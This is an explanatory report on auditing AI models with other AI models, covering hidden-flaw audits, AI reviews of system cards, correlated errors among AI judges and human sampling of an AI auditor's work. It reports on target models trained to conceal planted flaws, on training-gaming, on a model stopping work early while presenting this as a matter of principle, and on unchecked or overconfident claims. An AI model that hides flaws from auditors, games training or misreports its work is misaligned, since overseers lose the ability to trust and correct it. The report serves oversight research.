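Tools that read or alter a model's internals raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were trained on documents and then with the milder method of concealment. On targets trained with the stronger method, the tools lowered average success by three to four percentage points. The hardest targets were trained on example conversations and with the stronger method. Average success on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. The researchers had tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 targets, all trained with the milder method, which may explain a small part of the difference.

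The experiment establishes that recall depends heavily on how the target acquired its flaw. The text-continuation helper found 86.6% of the planted behaviours in one group of targets but was of little use in another. The experiment's figures are not an estimate of how many flaws Anthropic's own audits miss. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that worked within a tight limit, whereas the audit of Opus 4.8 used Mythos Preview as one of its auditors and ran thousands of sessions. The targets in AuditBench are also weaker than the models that companies now release.

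### Flaws that nobody planted

A company that audits a new model doesn't know how the model's flaws arose or which of these groups they most resemble. Sheshadri and colleagues think natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internal calculations, and earlier research found that this leaves fairly easy-to-read traces. A flaw that grew gradually during ordinary training may be spread more widely through those calculations.

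Natural flaws can also come from training that seems unrelated to them. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents, and later discovered that this had contributed to dishonesty. An auditor looking for a deliberately planted lie would have had little reason to suspect business training. Anthropic dropped the training for Opus 4.8. In a simulated shop run by the testing company Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 no longer showed its predecessor's worrying behaviour, but it made less money because it fell for more scams and negotiated worse deals.

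Planted flaws may also be harder to find than natural ones. The target models in AuditBench were specially trained to hide their flaws, while a model that developed a flaw by accident may reveal it to anyone who asks the right question. So a low score on planted flaws doesn't mean that an auditor will miss most natural ones. A high score is limited evidence too, because the researchers had to think of each flaw before they could plant it. Their tests therefore leave out unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, which the auditor may not think to look for either.

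### Claude's reviews of Anthropic's assessments

Anthropic has begun to have a model check part of its system cards, a type of governance document, before publication. The card for Opus 4.8 contains a section called "Claude's review of this assessment". The "Claude" in the title is Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from the same family, which reviewed the account of Opus 4.8's behaviour.

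Anthropic gave the reviewer a near-final draft of the alignment section and access to many internal Slack channels, which contained most of the staff's discussion of the assessment. The reviewer could also direct other agents to look into particular points. Anthropic asked it to compare the draft with the discussions, report any serious misrepresentation or omission, and write a short opinion for publication. The opinion was to leave out commercially sensitive material, details that could help people misuse the model, and claims the company could not yet support.

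The reviewer was also told to avoid earlier reviews of this kind. Without that instruction, the model had found the review for the Opus 4.7 card and written a very similar one. The same could happen when a model reviews a document every quarter, because last quarter's report may be among the files it can search.

The reviewer called the draft broadly accurate and candid. It found no false statements and no sign of omissions in bad faith, but it had three criticisms:

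- The draft concluded that the model's speculation about graders had not affected its outward behaviour. The reviewer wanted a clearer admission that no test looked specifically for a model that games its training.
- Staff had noticed the model stopping work early and presenting this as a matter of principle. The reviewer wanted the draft to connect these reports with evidence from the model's internals that it was aware of taking a shortcut.
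- One claim about transcripts from late in training needed confirmation that somebody had checked it on the version Anthropic was about to release.

Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of training-gaming, but it does not say that it changed the draft. In the published summary of findings, Anthropic still states that the trend did not lead to more unwanted behaviour, without mentioning there that better measurements would be ideal. The published list of complaints from early users includes early stopping but not the evidence from the model's internals. Anthropic printed the review, so readers can see the criticisms, but they have to connect them with the relevant passages themselves.

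Anthropic repeated the exercise for Opus 5, with Claude Mythos 5 as the reviewer. This time the main criticisms contained information about the model. Internal reports suggested that Opus 5 can pass on claims from agents it directs to the user without checking them, and the draft did not discuss this. The reviewer also judged that the draft understated how often early users had seen the model make a confident claim and later retract it. Anthropic's measurements suggested the rate was elevated.

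The review for Opus 5 ends with the statement "we made revisions in response to this review". Mythos 5 wrote that sentence as part of its suggested text for the card, presumably before anyone could have revised anything, so it is not good evidence that the revisions happened. In its own reply, Anthropic says only that it plans to study settings with several agents and develop better measures of overconfidence. The published section on early users lists overconfident claims first, but it gives none of the measurements the reviewer mentioned. An outsider can't tell whether that list changed without seeing the draft.

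The practice has also spread beyond system cards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as a group, has a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment".

These reviews are closer to verification than to evaluation, in Brundage and colleagues' terms. The reviewer checked whether a document matched what the company's staff had written to one another, but did not test Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. If the staff had overlooked a dangerous behaviour, Slack would contain no discussion of it and the draft could still match the record. The review could also miss a concern that people raised only in a meeting.

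Outside readers can't check the comparison either, since they have neither the Slack messages nor the draft. Anthropic chose the reviewer, the instructions and the records it could search. The limits on what the published opinion could include are reasonable for a company to set, but readers can't tell whether they led the reviewer to leave out a concern. An outside auditor with the same access would at least have no stake in how the card is received.

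The reviews are still worth having. No outsider could have known that Anthropic's staff had seen Opus 5 pass on unchecked claims, and the review made this public. The favourable parts are much harder to interpret. Mythos 5 found no misrepresentation among the findings it checked, but the review does not give the number of findings or how reliably Mythos 5 catches such errors. Anthropic could measure that reliability with AuditBench's method, by deleting a known concern from a draft or inserting a false statement and counting how often the reviewer notices.

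## When the auditor shares the audited model's weaknesses

Anthropic uses Claude models to audit other Claude models, and OpenAI built its code reviewer on the same model as its code writer. If a model makes a mistake because it learned something false in training, a second model that learned the same thing will probably miss the mistake.

### How often two auditors miss the same defect

Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of the defects in a program. If their misses are independent, the second misses 20% of the defects the first missed, so together they miss 4%. If they always miss the same defects, together they still miss 20%, because the second auditor finds nothing the first one missed.

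Most pairs fall somewhere in between, and a correlation measures where. For each defect, let A be 1 if the first auditor misses it and 0 if it finds it, and let B be the same for the second auditor. If both have the miss rate p, then A and B each have a mean of p and a variance of p(1 − p). The product A × B is 1 only when both auditors miss the defect, so its mean is the joint miss rate. By the definition of correlation:

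r = (joint miss rate − p²) ÷ p(1 − p)

Rearranging gives:

joint miss rate = p² + r·p(1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. The two auditors together miss 12% of the defects, three times as many as independent auditors would.

| Correlation r | Both miss, if each misses 20% | First auditor's misses that the second finds | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
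| 0 | 4% | 80% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 10% |

If two auditors each have a miss rate of 20% and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, their joint miss rate is 12%. Halving the correlation reduces it to 8%, but halving both auditors' miss rates reduces it to 5.5%. Two accurate auditors can therefore have a lower joint miss rate than two weak ones, even if their misses are more correlated.

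The formula counts a defect as caught if either auditor reports it, so the team also has to deal with false alarms from both. The correlation alone doesn't show what causes it. Two auditors may share a false belief, or some defects may be hard for everyone to find.

With three auditors, pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often all three miss the same problem. If each misses 20% of problems and every pair jointly misses 12%, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from 4% to 12%. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a general proof of this limitation by Chen. A company that uses a panel of auditors therefore has to measure directly how often they all fail together.

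### Measurements of shared errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one of them, HELM, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the other, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Having the same developer raised agreement by only about 2 to 7 percentage points, so models from different companies showed most of the same overlap. More accurate models had more similar errors.

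These percentages describe what models answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they are not values of r. They do matter when one model judges another. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers as the answer key for the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It understated the accuracy of models stronger than itself.

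*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure of how similar two models' answers are. Like Cohen's kappa, it corrects for chance agreement, which is high when both models are usually right. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option.

Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and this pattern held after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Among 130 models, the more capable ones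 made more similar mistakes, even though Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The researchers could not show that similarity caused the higher scores.

Two studies from 2026 measure r. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

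Kohli converts the correlation, r, into an effective number of judges, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r). For nine judges this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, so the panel provides roughly as much information as two independent judges. However, a third of the items came from the ones that people disagreed on most, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model judged which of two answers was better in 400 pairs, and was right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. At an error rate of 8%, that correlation means a second judge corrects only about 40% of the first one's errors. The evidence that better models fail more alike therefore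 extends to fairly recent ones, although choosing between two answers is simpler than searching a program for defects.

Models also make the same mistakes on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote gave no way to tell which one. A company that uses several models to check compliance may therefore learn more by sending the questions the models disagree on to a lawyer than by counting votes.

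*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to real auditing. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and planted 150 errors in them. In one round of reviews, Claude found 56 of the errors in a fresh session and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 and both missed 65, a correlation of about 0.31. Most of the shared misses came from the models' high miss rates rather than the correlation, since independent reviewers with the same miss rates would still have both missed about 54. The figures are rough, because a program matched the findings to the planted errors and nobody checked its matches by hand.

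As in AuditBench, running the same auditor again helps less than its average recall suggests. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), a GPT-5.6 model reviewed 110 faulty Python functions written by Claude Haiku 4.5. A single reading found 10.7% of the faults on average. If the readings had been independent, eight of them would have found about 60% of the faults, but together they found 30%. They also flagged 16% of the correct functions.

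### Self-preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own or a related model's output higher than equally good work by others. It is a scoring bias, so it can occur even when the model detects every fault. Suppose Claude and GPT each write a risk register for the lender, and both leave out the same control. A Claude judge with self-preference might detect both omissions and still give Claude's register an 8 and GPT's a 7. A judge with a blind spot for that control would miss the omission in both registers. The company could correct the first judge's scores if it knew the size of the bias, but adjusting the second judge's scores would not reveal the missing control.

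*Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a self-preference test, which examined whether Claude models rate a transcript more favourably when told that Claude wrote it. Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 showed a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed clear favouritism, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in between.

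A bias of 0.2 points would rarely change a verdict unless the score was already close to a pass mark. But the test measures only the effect of telling the judge who the author is. A judge might still favour a familiar writing style when the author isn't named.

Self-preference and shared errors can also be hard to separate. Dong cites research by Chen and colleagues in which judges preferred their own answers, with harmful results on questions they had got wrong. Such a judge may be repeating its original mistake rather than favouring an answer because it is its own. The same explanation could apply to the favouritism towards similar models that Goel and colleagues found.

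### The objection to Claude auditing Claude

Anthropic used Opus 4.7 to help audit its successor, Opus 4.8. Because the two models come from the same company and probably had similar training, their agreement may show only that they share assumptions about what counts as good behaviour.

The lender's customer-service model from the earlier example might tell a wrongly rejected customer that "our decisions follow a careful process". A person might call this an evasion, but a judge that learned in training to give the same kind of answer might score it as honest and tactful.

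This objection holds despite the low self-preference score. A judge that knows Claude wrote the reply and treats it like anyone else's would still pass the evasion if it considers evasive replies acceptable.

Outside testers address this problem better. Those who tested Opus 4.8 used models from several companies, which limits the influence of assumptions that only Anthropic's models share but does less about assumptions that all leading models share. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, three judges from three companies were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges. The outside tests also covered fewer scenarios than Anthropic's own.

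Planting flaws in a model is the most direct test, but in AuditBench a Claude model audited Llama models, so the results don't show whether Claude is worse at auditing other Claudes. To find out, researchers could plant the same flaws in a Claude model and a GPT model, then have a Claude auditor and a GPT auditor each examine both. If the Claude auditor missed more flaws in the Claude model, and the GPT auditor missed more in the GPT model, the objection would be right.

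Until someone runs such a test, the objection is a good reason to put less weight on agreement between Claude models, but it is not evidence that the audit missed a fault in Opus 4.8.

### Using another developer's model

Many companies respond to this problem by having a different developer's model review the work, hoping to lower r. The evidence that this works is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a large Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. A second model helped most when its errors differed most from the first model's, but the study tested only six arrangements.

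In Song's experiment, one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. Much of this gain may have come from GPT-5.4's lower miss rate rather than from mixing developers. On the documents that allowed a comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance.

An auditor that misses more errors can cancel the benefit of using a different model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review and rewrite them without running any code.

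| Writer | Correct with no review | After Claude's review | After GPT-5.5's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's solutions, it fixed three and broke 13 that had been correct. GPT-5.5's own solutions improved when either model reviewed them. The best mixed arrangement, in which GPT-5.5 wrote and Claude reviewed, did no better than Claude working alone and cost nearly twice as much. In this experiment the reviewer could replace the program, so a false alarm could break correct code. If the reviewer could only comment, the developer could reject a bad suggestion.

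Pairing a strong model with a much weaker one can lower r a lot. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small, openly available ones, which were wrong about 34% of the time. Under the formula for unequal error rates, these numbers mean that a strong and a weak judge would both be wrong in about 3.6% of cases, compared with 4.8% for two strong judges. But the mixed pair would disagree in about 35% of cases instead of 6%, and somebody would have to settle each disagreement. Most companies would probably do better to spend that time checking a strong model's findings.

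### Using different evidence

Some defects are invisible to every model because the material lacks the facts needed to recognise them. In Dong's test, auditors from the first three model families missed 57 of the 110 faulty functions on every reading. Two models later examined these 57 and agreed that for 44 of them, the written specification did not settle what the function should do. Another developer's model would read the same incomplete specification. Supplying the missing requirement could lower every auditor's miss rate and would remove one cause of their shared misses.

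Using a different kind of AI model as the auditor does not make its errors independent if it judges the same text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with two specialised grading models and found that the errors of the two kinds were correlated.

A program that applies fixed rules can miss very different faults from those a language model misses. Dong planted faults in 140 small tables of scientific data. A program with rules based on the tables' documentation caught 92 of them, a language model caught 65, and together they caught 112. The correlation between their misses was about 0.07, so the misses were nearly independent. The program raised no false alarms on 140 clean tables, and the model flagged four of them.

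The model and the program each caught faults the other could not. The model found none of the 20 faults in which rows appeared twice, because it is bad at comparing many rows. But it noticed that three atoms whose radii differ by 135 picometres cannot have an average radius of 1.6. Somebody had converted that one value to another unit, and the program had no rule to catch this.

Rule-based checks can also miss a whole class of errors. Dong tested a program that checks whether the numbers in a scientific report match the results file and the log of the calculation. It caught all 49 reports with a mismatch, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared in all three places. The language model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the answer from the code, although two of its objections rested on wrong calculations.

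Changing how a model examines the evidence may help as well. *Theoria* (2026) compares a method that checks an argument one step at a time with two that judge it as a whole. At least one method erred on 15 problems, but all three erred on only two of them. That is encouraging, though 15 problems are too few to reliably estimate the correlation between the methods' errors.

### Running the code

Running a program can lower both p and r, because the result doesn't depend on what a model predicts the program will do. Dong reran the calculations behind the 74 faulty reports and compared the output with the reported numbers, which caught 70 of the faults. The other four involved values so close to zero that the comparison treated the difference as rounding.

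A test helps less when the model that wrote the code also chooses the test. A model that didn't consider oversized uploads while writing a website may not consider them while testing it either, in which case the test passes despite the fault. The test's expected answer also has to come from somewhere other than the code, as with the shop's 12% discount.

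## How people can check an AI auditor's work

A person's judgement is another source of evidence that doesn't depend on what a model learned in training. But people's time is limited, so an organisation has to decide which parts of an AI auditor's work people will check. They can confirm every finding, check a random sample of the work, or review only the cases that the system refers to them.

### Three arrangements

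Having people check every finding protects whoever receives the findings. Curl's maintainers checked every report from Anthropic's scanner and so caught the one whose fix would have created a vulnerability. Checking every finding also measures the auditor's precision exactly. If people confirm 180 of 200 findings, the precision is 90%. People can't check everything when findings arrive faster than they can read them, as happened in Anthropic's open-source scans.

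The best argument for sampling is that the number of cases people need to check hardly depends on how many the auditor handles. A random sample of 299 cases measures the auditor's error rate about as precisely whether it is drawn from 100,000 cases or 10 million, so people can take their time over each one. The sample can also include cases in which the auditor reported nothing. But most individual mistakes fall outside the sample and are not caught.

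With escalation, the system handles routine cases itself and sends the serious or uncertain ones to people. This saves experts' limited time for the cases where they help most, which a team can partly predict. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, found that AI reviewers were worse at large, mixed code changes and at bugs that depend on distant parts of the program. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 13% of developers already used AI to decide which pull requests deserved their attention.

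If people review only the cases an AI auditor is unsure about, they never see the mistakes it makes with confidence. Reviewing only the cases on which several models disagree has the same weakness, because the models can all agree on a wrong answer.

| Arrangement | What people read | What they can measure | What they don't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm every finding | Everything the auditor reports | Precision | Defects the auditor missed |
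| Check a random sample | Some findings and some passed cases | Precision and, roughly, recall | Most individual mistakes |
| See escalated cases | Cases the system finds serious or doubtful | How often people overrule it on those cases | Confident mistakes |

### Sampling the cases that the auditor passed

Reading the reported findings doesn't measure recall, so people also need to look for defects in cases the auditor passed.

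If a person checks 299 randomly chosen cases that the AI auditor passed and finds no defect, the organisation can rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence. If 1% of the passed cases were defective, each randomly chosen case would have a 0.99 probability of being sound, and the probability that all 299 were sound would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or 0.0495, just under 5%.

If a sample has no defects, the number of cases needed to rule out a given error rate with 95% confidence is roughly three divided by that rate. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 cases, above 1% takes 299, and above 0.1% takes 2,995. If the plan allows one defect in the sample, ruling out a rate above 1% takes 473 cases. The team has to choose the plan before it starts, because adding cases until the result looks good invalidates the 95% confidence level.

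A reviewer can have poor recall even when few of the changes it passes are faulty. If the careful team in the earlier example submitted 100,000 changes and 2% were faulty, the reviewer would catch 1,600 faults, miss 400 and pass 88,600 changes. Only 0.45% of the passed changes would be faulty, and a sample of 299 passed changes would include no faulty ones about one time in four.

The team would then know that at most 1% of the passed changes, or 886, were faulty. If people had also confirmed the 1,600 correct findings, they could conclude only that recall was at least 1,600 ÷ 2,486, or 64%. When defects are rare, a random sample gives good evidence of how many faults get through but weak evidence of what share the auditor catches.

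The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every defect in the sample. If they would notice only half, finding no defects in 299 cases rules out only defect rates above 2%. At 20 minutes each, checking 299 cases takes about 100 hours.

### Planting faults

A team can measure recall with fewer cases by planting known faults and counting how many the auditor reports. It should plant them in a copy of the material so that none end up in the real product.

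If the auditor catches 40 of 50 planted faults, its measured recall is 80%. With only 50 faults, though, luck could have moved that figure a good deal. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the range, is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the measured recall, n is the number of faults, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.8 and n = 50, the formula gives (0.838 ± 0.117) ÷ 1.077, a range of about 67% to 89%. Catching 160 of 200 faults would narrow the range to about 74% to 85%.

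The range around a recall estimate accounts for chance, but not for a poor choice of planted bugs. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that Claude caught all five textbook bugs, such as a wrong rule for leap years, on every run. When the bugs depended on knowledge of a particular business, detection ranged from 0% to 100%. In one function that used the wrong method to estimate interest rates between known points, all five reviews commented on something else and called the method correct. A lender that planted only textbook bugs would measure recall near 100% but learn little about how well the auditor catches bugs specific to its business.

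Planted faults can also be too hard to find. When OpenAI tested its CriticGPT model in 2024, it paid people to plant bugs that an earlier critic had missed in at least one of three attempts. These bugs were harder for people to find than the ones ChatGPT had produced by itself.

Past mistakes are a more realistic source of test cases. Yang and colleagues collected bugs that developers had found and fixed, and used each project's history to identify the change that introduced each one. They then gave an AI reviewer the project as it stood at that point, without telling it that there was a bug. The reviewer got credit if one of its top five comments identified the bug. The researchers checked 40 of their cases by hand and judged 37 valid, which gives a Wilson interval of 80% to 97% for the share of valid cases.

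The best reviewer, Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in open-source projects. It caught 79.6% of the bugs human reviewers had noticed before the change went in, but only 64.2% of those people discovered later. A company that builds its test only from its reviewers' old comments will probably overestimate the share of bugs a model finds. Scores were up to 25.5% lower on one large company's private code, so a company should build its test from its own history where it can.

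### What people add to a model's review

OpenAI's test of CriticGPT, a model now mainly of historical interest, directly compared people, models and teams of the two. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) had contractors review short pieces of code written by ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per review. For some reviews, they started from a draft review by CriticGPT, which they could edit.

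CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors working alone, but it also reported more problems that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent problems than it did. They often kept or deleted the model's comments, and less often added their own.

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a similar experiment with 29 developers, who reviewed small programs containing planted problems. Some worked by hand, and others started from a review by ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4. ChatGPT's reviews mentioned an average of 42% of the planted problems. Developers who started from them found a median of 50%, the same as those who worked by hand.

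The developers given ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it raised, and they mostly looked at the parts of the code it had commented on. Together, their reviews commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for the reviews done by hand. They reported more low-severity issues than developers working by hand, but not more high-severity ones, and they saved no time. In a third version of the task, the supplied review listed every planted problem. Developers kept nearly all of its comments and still took about as long as those working by hand, because they had to understand and check each one.

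In both experiments, people who started from a model's review had roughly the same recall as the model. This helped in OpenAI's test because CriticGPT was better than the contractors at finding these bugs. It didn't help Tufano and colleagues' developers, who were already about as good as the model. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so starting from their reviews should raise recall more often. But people who look only where the model looked will still miss the problems it missed, which are the ones a company most needs them to find.

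Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the person has submitted their own. This takes more time, but it keeps the two reviews separate, so the company can count what each one found alone.

### Automation bias

In their summary of the research, Liu and Gao describe two kinds of mistake that people make when they accept a machine's output too readily. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't mention. The narrow search in Tufano and colleagues' experiment could easily produce errors of omission.

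*Bias in the Loop* tests whether people accept wrong advice on documents. Its 2,784 participants checked figures that an AI system had extracted from tables in companies' greenhouse gas reports. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct a wrong figure when the correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. Reviewers will therefore tend to approve work when the approval form needs one click to accept and a written explanation to reject.

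Developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment kept 89% of a model's comments, but Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, found that real projects adopted only 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of people's. Effort could also explain the gap between 89% and 16.6%, because developers in the experiment had to act to remove a comment, while those in the projects had to act to adopt a suggestion. The quality of the suggestions may have differed too.

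Labelling work as AI-generated seems to make little difference to how people review it. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which reviewers' ratings of code depended on the author's seniority but not on whether the author disclosed using AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The label had no detectable effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

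In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 of 32 participants changed what they looked for when a label attributed the code to a language model. One test manager trusted such code more and gave it little attention unless there was time to spare. These studies are about code written by AI, so labelling an AI auditor's findings may have a different effect.

A model's explanations can make people rely on the model too much. Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations helped only when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem unaided. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice also reduced over-reliance.

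A model improves a person's judgement when it supplies something the person can check, such as a test that crashes the website with an oversized upload. The person can run the test and see whether the website crashes. If the model instead supplies a persuasive paragraph about why a risk deserves a likelihood score of 2, and the person lacks the figures or the time to check it, the model has in effect made the decision.

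An organisation can find out which of these is happening by testing the people as well as the model. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts student work with deliberately wrong marks, some too harsh and some too lenient. A company could add a few false findings to an auditor's report, and some unjustified passes to the cases the auditor sends for checking. If the checkers confirm most of the false findings, their confirmations are weak evidence of the auditor's precision. One of the researchers, quoted in Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), says that people tend to assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

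### Whether people can keep pace

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI's help. The company met the goal in ten months, and by the end AI had written about 90% of its pull requests.

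Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The company handled the difference mostly by automating reviews.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

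The typical reviewer kept writing about three reviews with comments per month, while approvals without comments roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves a change without commenting may still have read it carefully, but the approval leaves no evidence of that. Late in the period, the company also began letting some changes through with an AI review and automatic approval.

He and colleagues see two measures as evidence against a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures can miss bugs that nobody has discovered yet. The company was also unusually keen on AI, so other companies may change more slowly.

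Reviewers may also become less strict with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over those months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. But the agents may have improved, which would justify the extra approvals, and the study had no direct measure of code quality to rule this out.

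Developers describe their own reviewing rather differently. Of the 239 people in Rahman and colleagues' survey, 61.1% said they required more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If they still had doubts, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. These were not the same people as at He and colleagues' company, and many may do what they say, but some may not follow through when they have 40 pull requests to review.

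These results support the argument that AI has to watch AI. McAleese and colleagues wrote in 2024 that typical people could no longer evaluate models' output consistently without help, and that models would keep improving while human intelligence would not. Progress since then supports their view. In Yang and colleagues' test, the best reviewer's recall rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. If a model catches more bugs than a hurried person does, waiting for the person's approval delays the work and may add little safety.

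Somebody must still decide whether to accept the remaining risk. A lender, for example, has to decide how many wrongful rejections are acceptable and answer for that decision, sometimes by law. And if models also supply the reference labels used to judge other models, the comparison won't reveal an error they all share.

I find the reply convincing about decisions and measurement, but it doesn't show that people must read everything.

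If people check 299 randomly chosen cases that the auditor has passed and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that its error rate among passed cases is below 1%. The sample doesn't need to grow with the number of cases passed, so people can still measure the auditor's errors after they stop reading all its work. But a 1% error rate in 10 million cases is 100,000 errors, so the organisation has to set a lower limit on the error rate as the volume grows.

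Sampling fails if the checkers can't recognise defects, and OpenAI's contractors missed many when they had 50 minutes for each review. Planted faults avoid this problem because whoever planted them already knows what the auditor should find. For ordinary cases, the checkers need more time, relevant expertise and tests they can run. Yu and colleagues also suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person look at long runs of approvals by the same reviewer.

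### One audit, from the first reading to the release

Suppose the lender from the earlier examples audits its loan-screening system before each monthly update. This month's audit covers 400 code changes, a revised risk register and new technical documentation. The model flags problems in 30 of the code changes and passes the other 370.

| Part of the audit | What the model does | What a person verifies at the source | What stops the release |
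|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Reads all 400 changes and writes a test for each suspected bug where it can | Runs the tests for the 30 findings, and reads 60 randomly chosen passed changes | An unfixed critical bug, or a serious one among the 60 |
| Risk scores | Drafts each row, with a reason for every score | Compares the reasons with recent loan applications, and asks branch staff | A score of 12 or more that the board has not accepted |
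| Controls | Lists each control and the records that would show it works | Reads those records | A control that staff don't carry out, if a score depends on it |
| Legal requirements | Matches each requirement with a passage in the documentation | Opens the passage and any work it cites | A requirement without real evidence behind it |

Before the audit, an engineer plants 50 of the lender's past bugs in a copy of the code. The model catches 40, so it probably catches between 67% and 89% of such bugs. The lender has decided in advance that if the lower figure is below 60%, it will stop the release and have people review more of the code.

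Checking the 60 passed changes takes 20 hours, at 20 minutes each. If all are sound, the lender can rule out an error rate above 5%. If it still has found no defects after five such months, it will have checked 300 changes and can rule out an average error rate above 1% for the period. It has to restart the count if it changes the model or the instructions.

The log records the model's version, its instructions, the files it could open and every finding, including those the harness filtered out. For each human decision, the log records who made it, what they thought before they saw the model's answer, what they decided and why, and how long they took. A manager can see, for example, if somebody approved 20 findings in two minutes. The engineer also mixes five false findings in with the 30 real reports and logs how many of the false ones the checkers reject.

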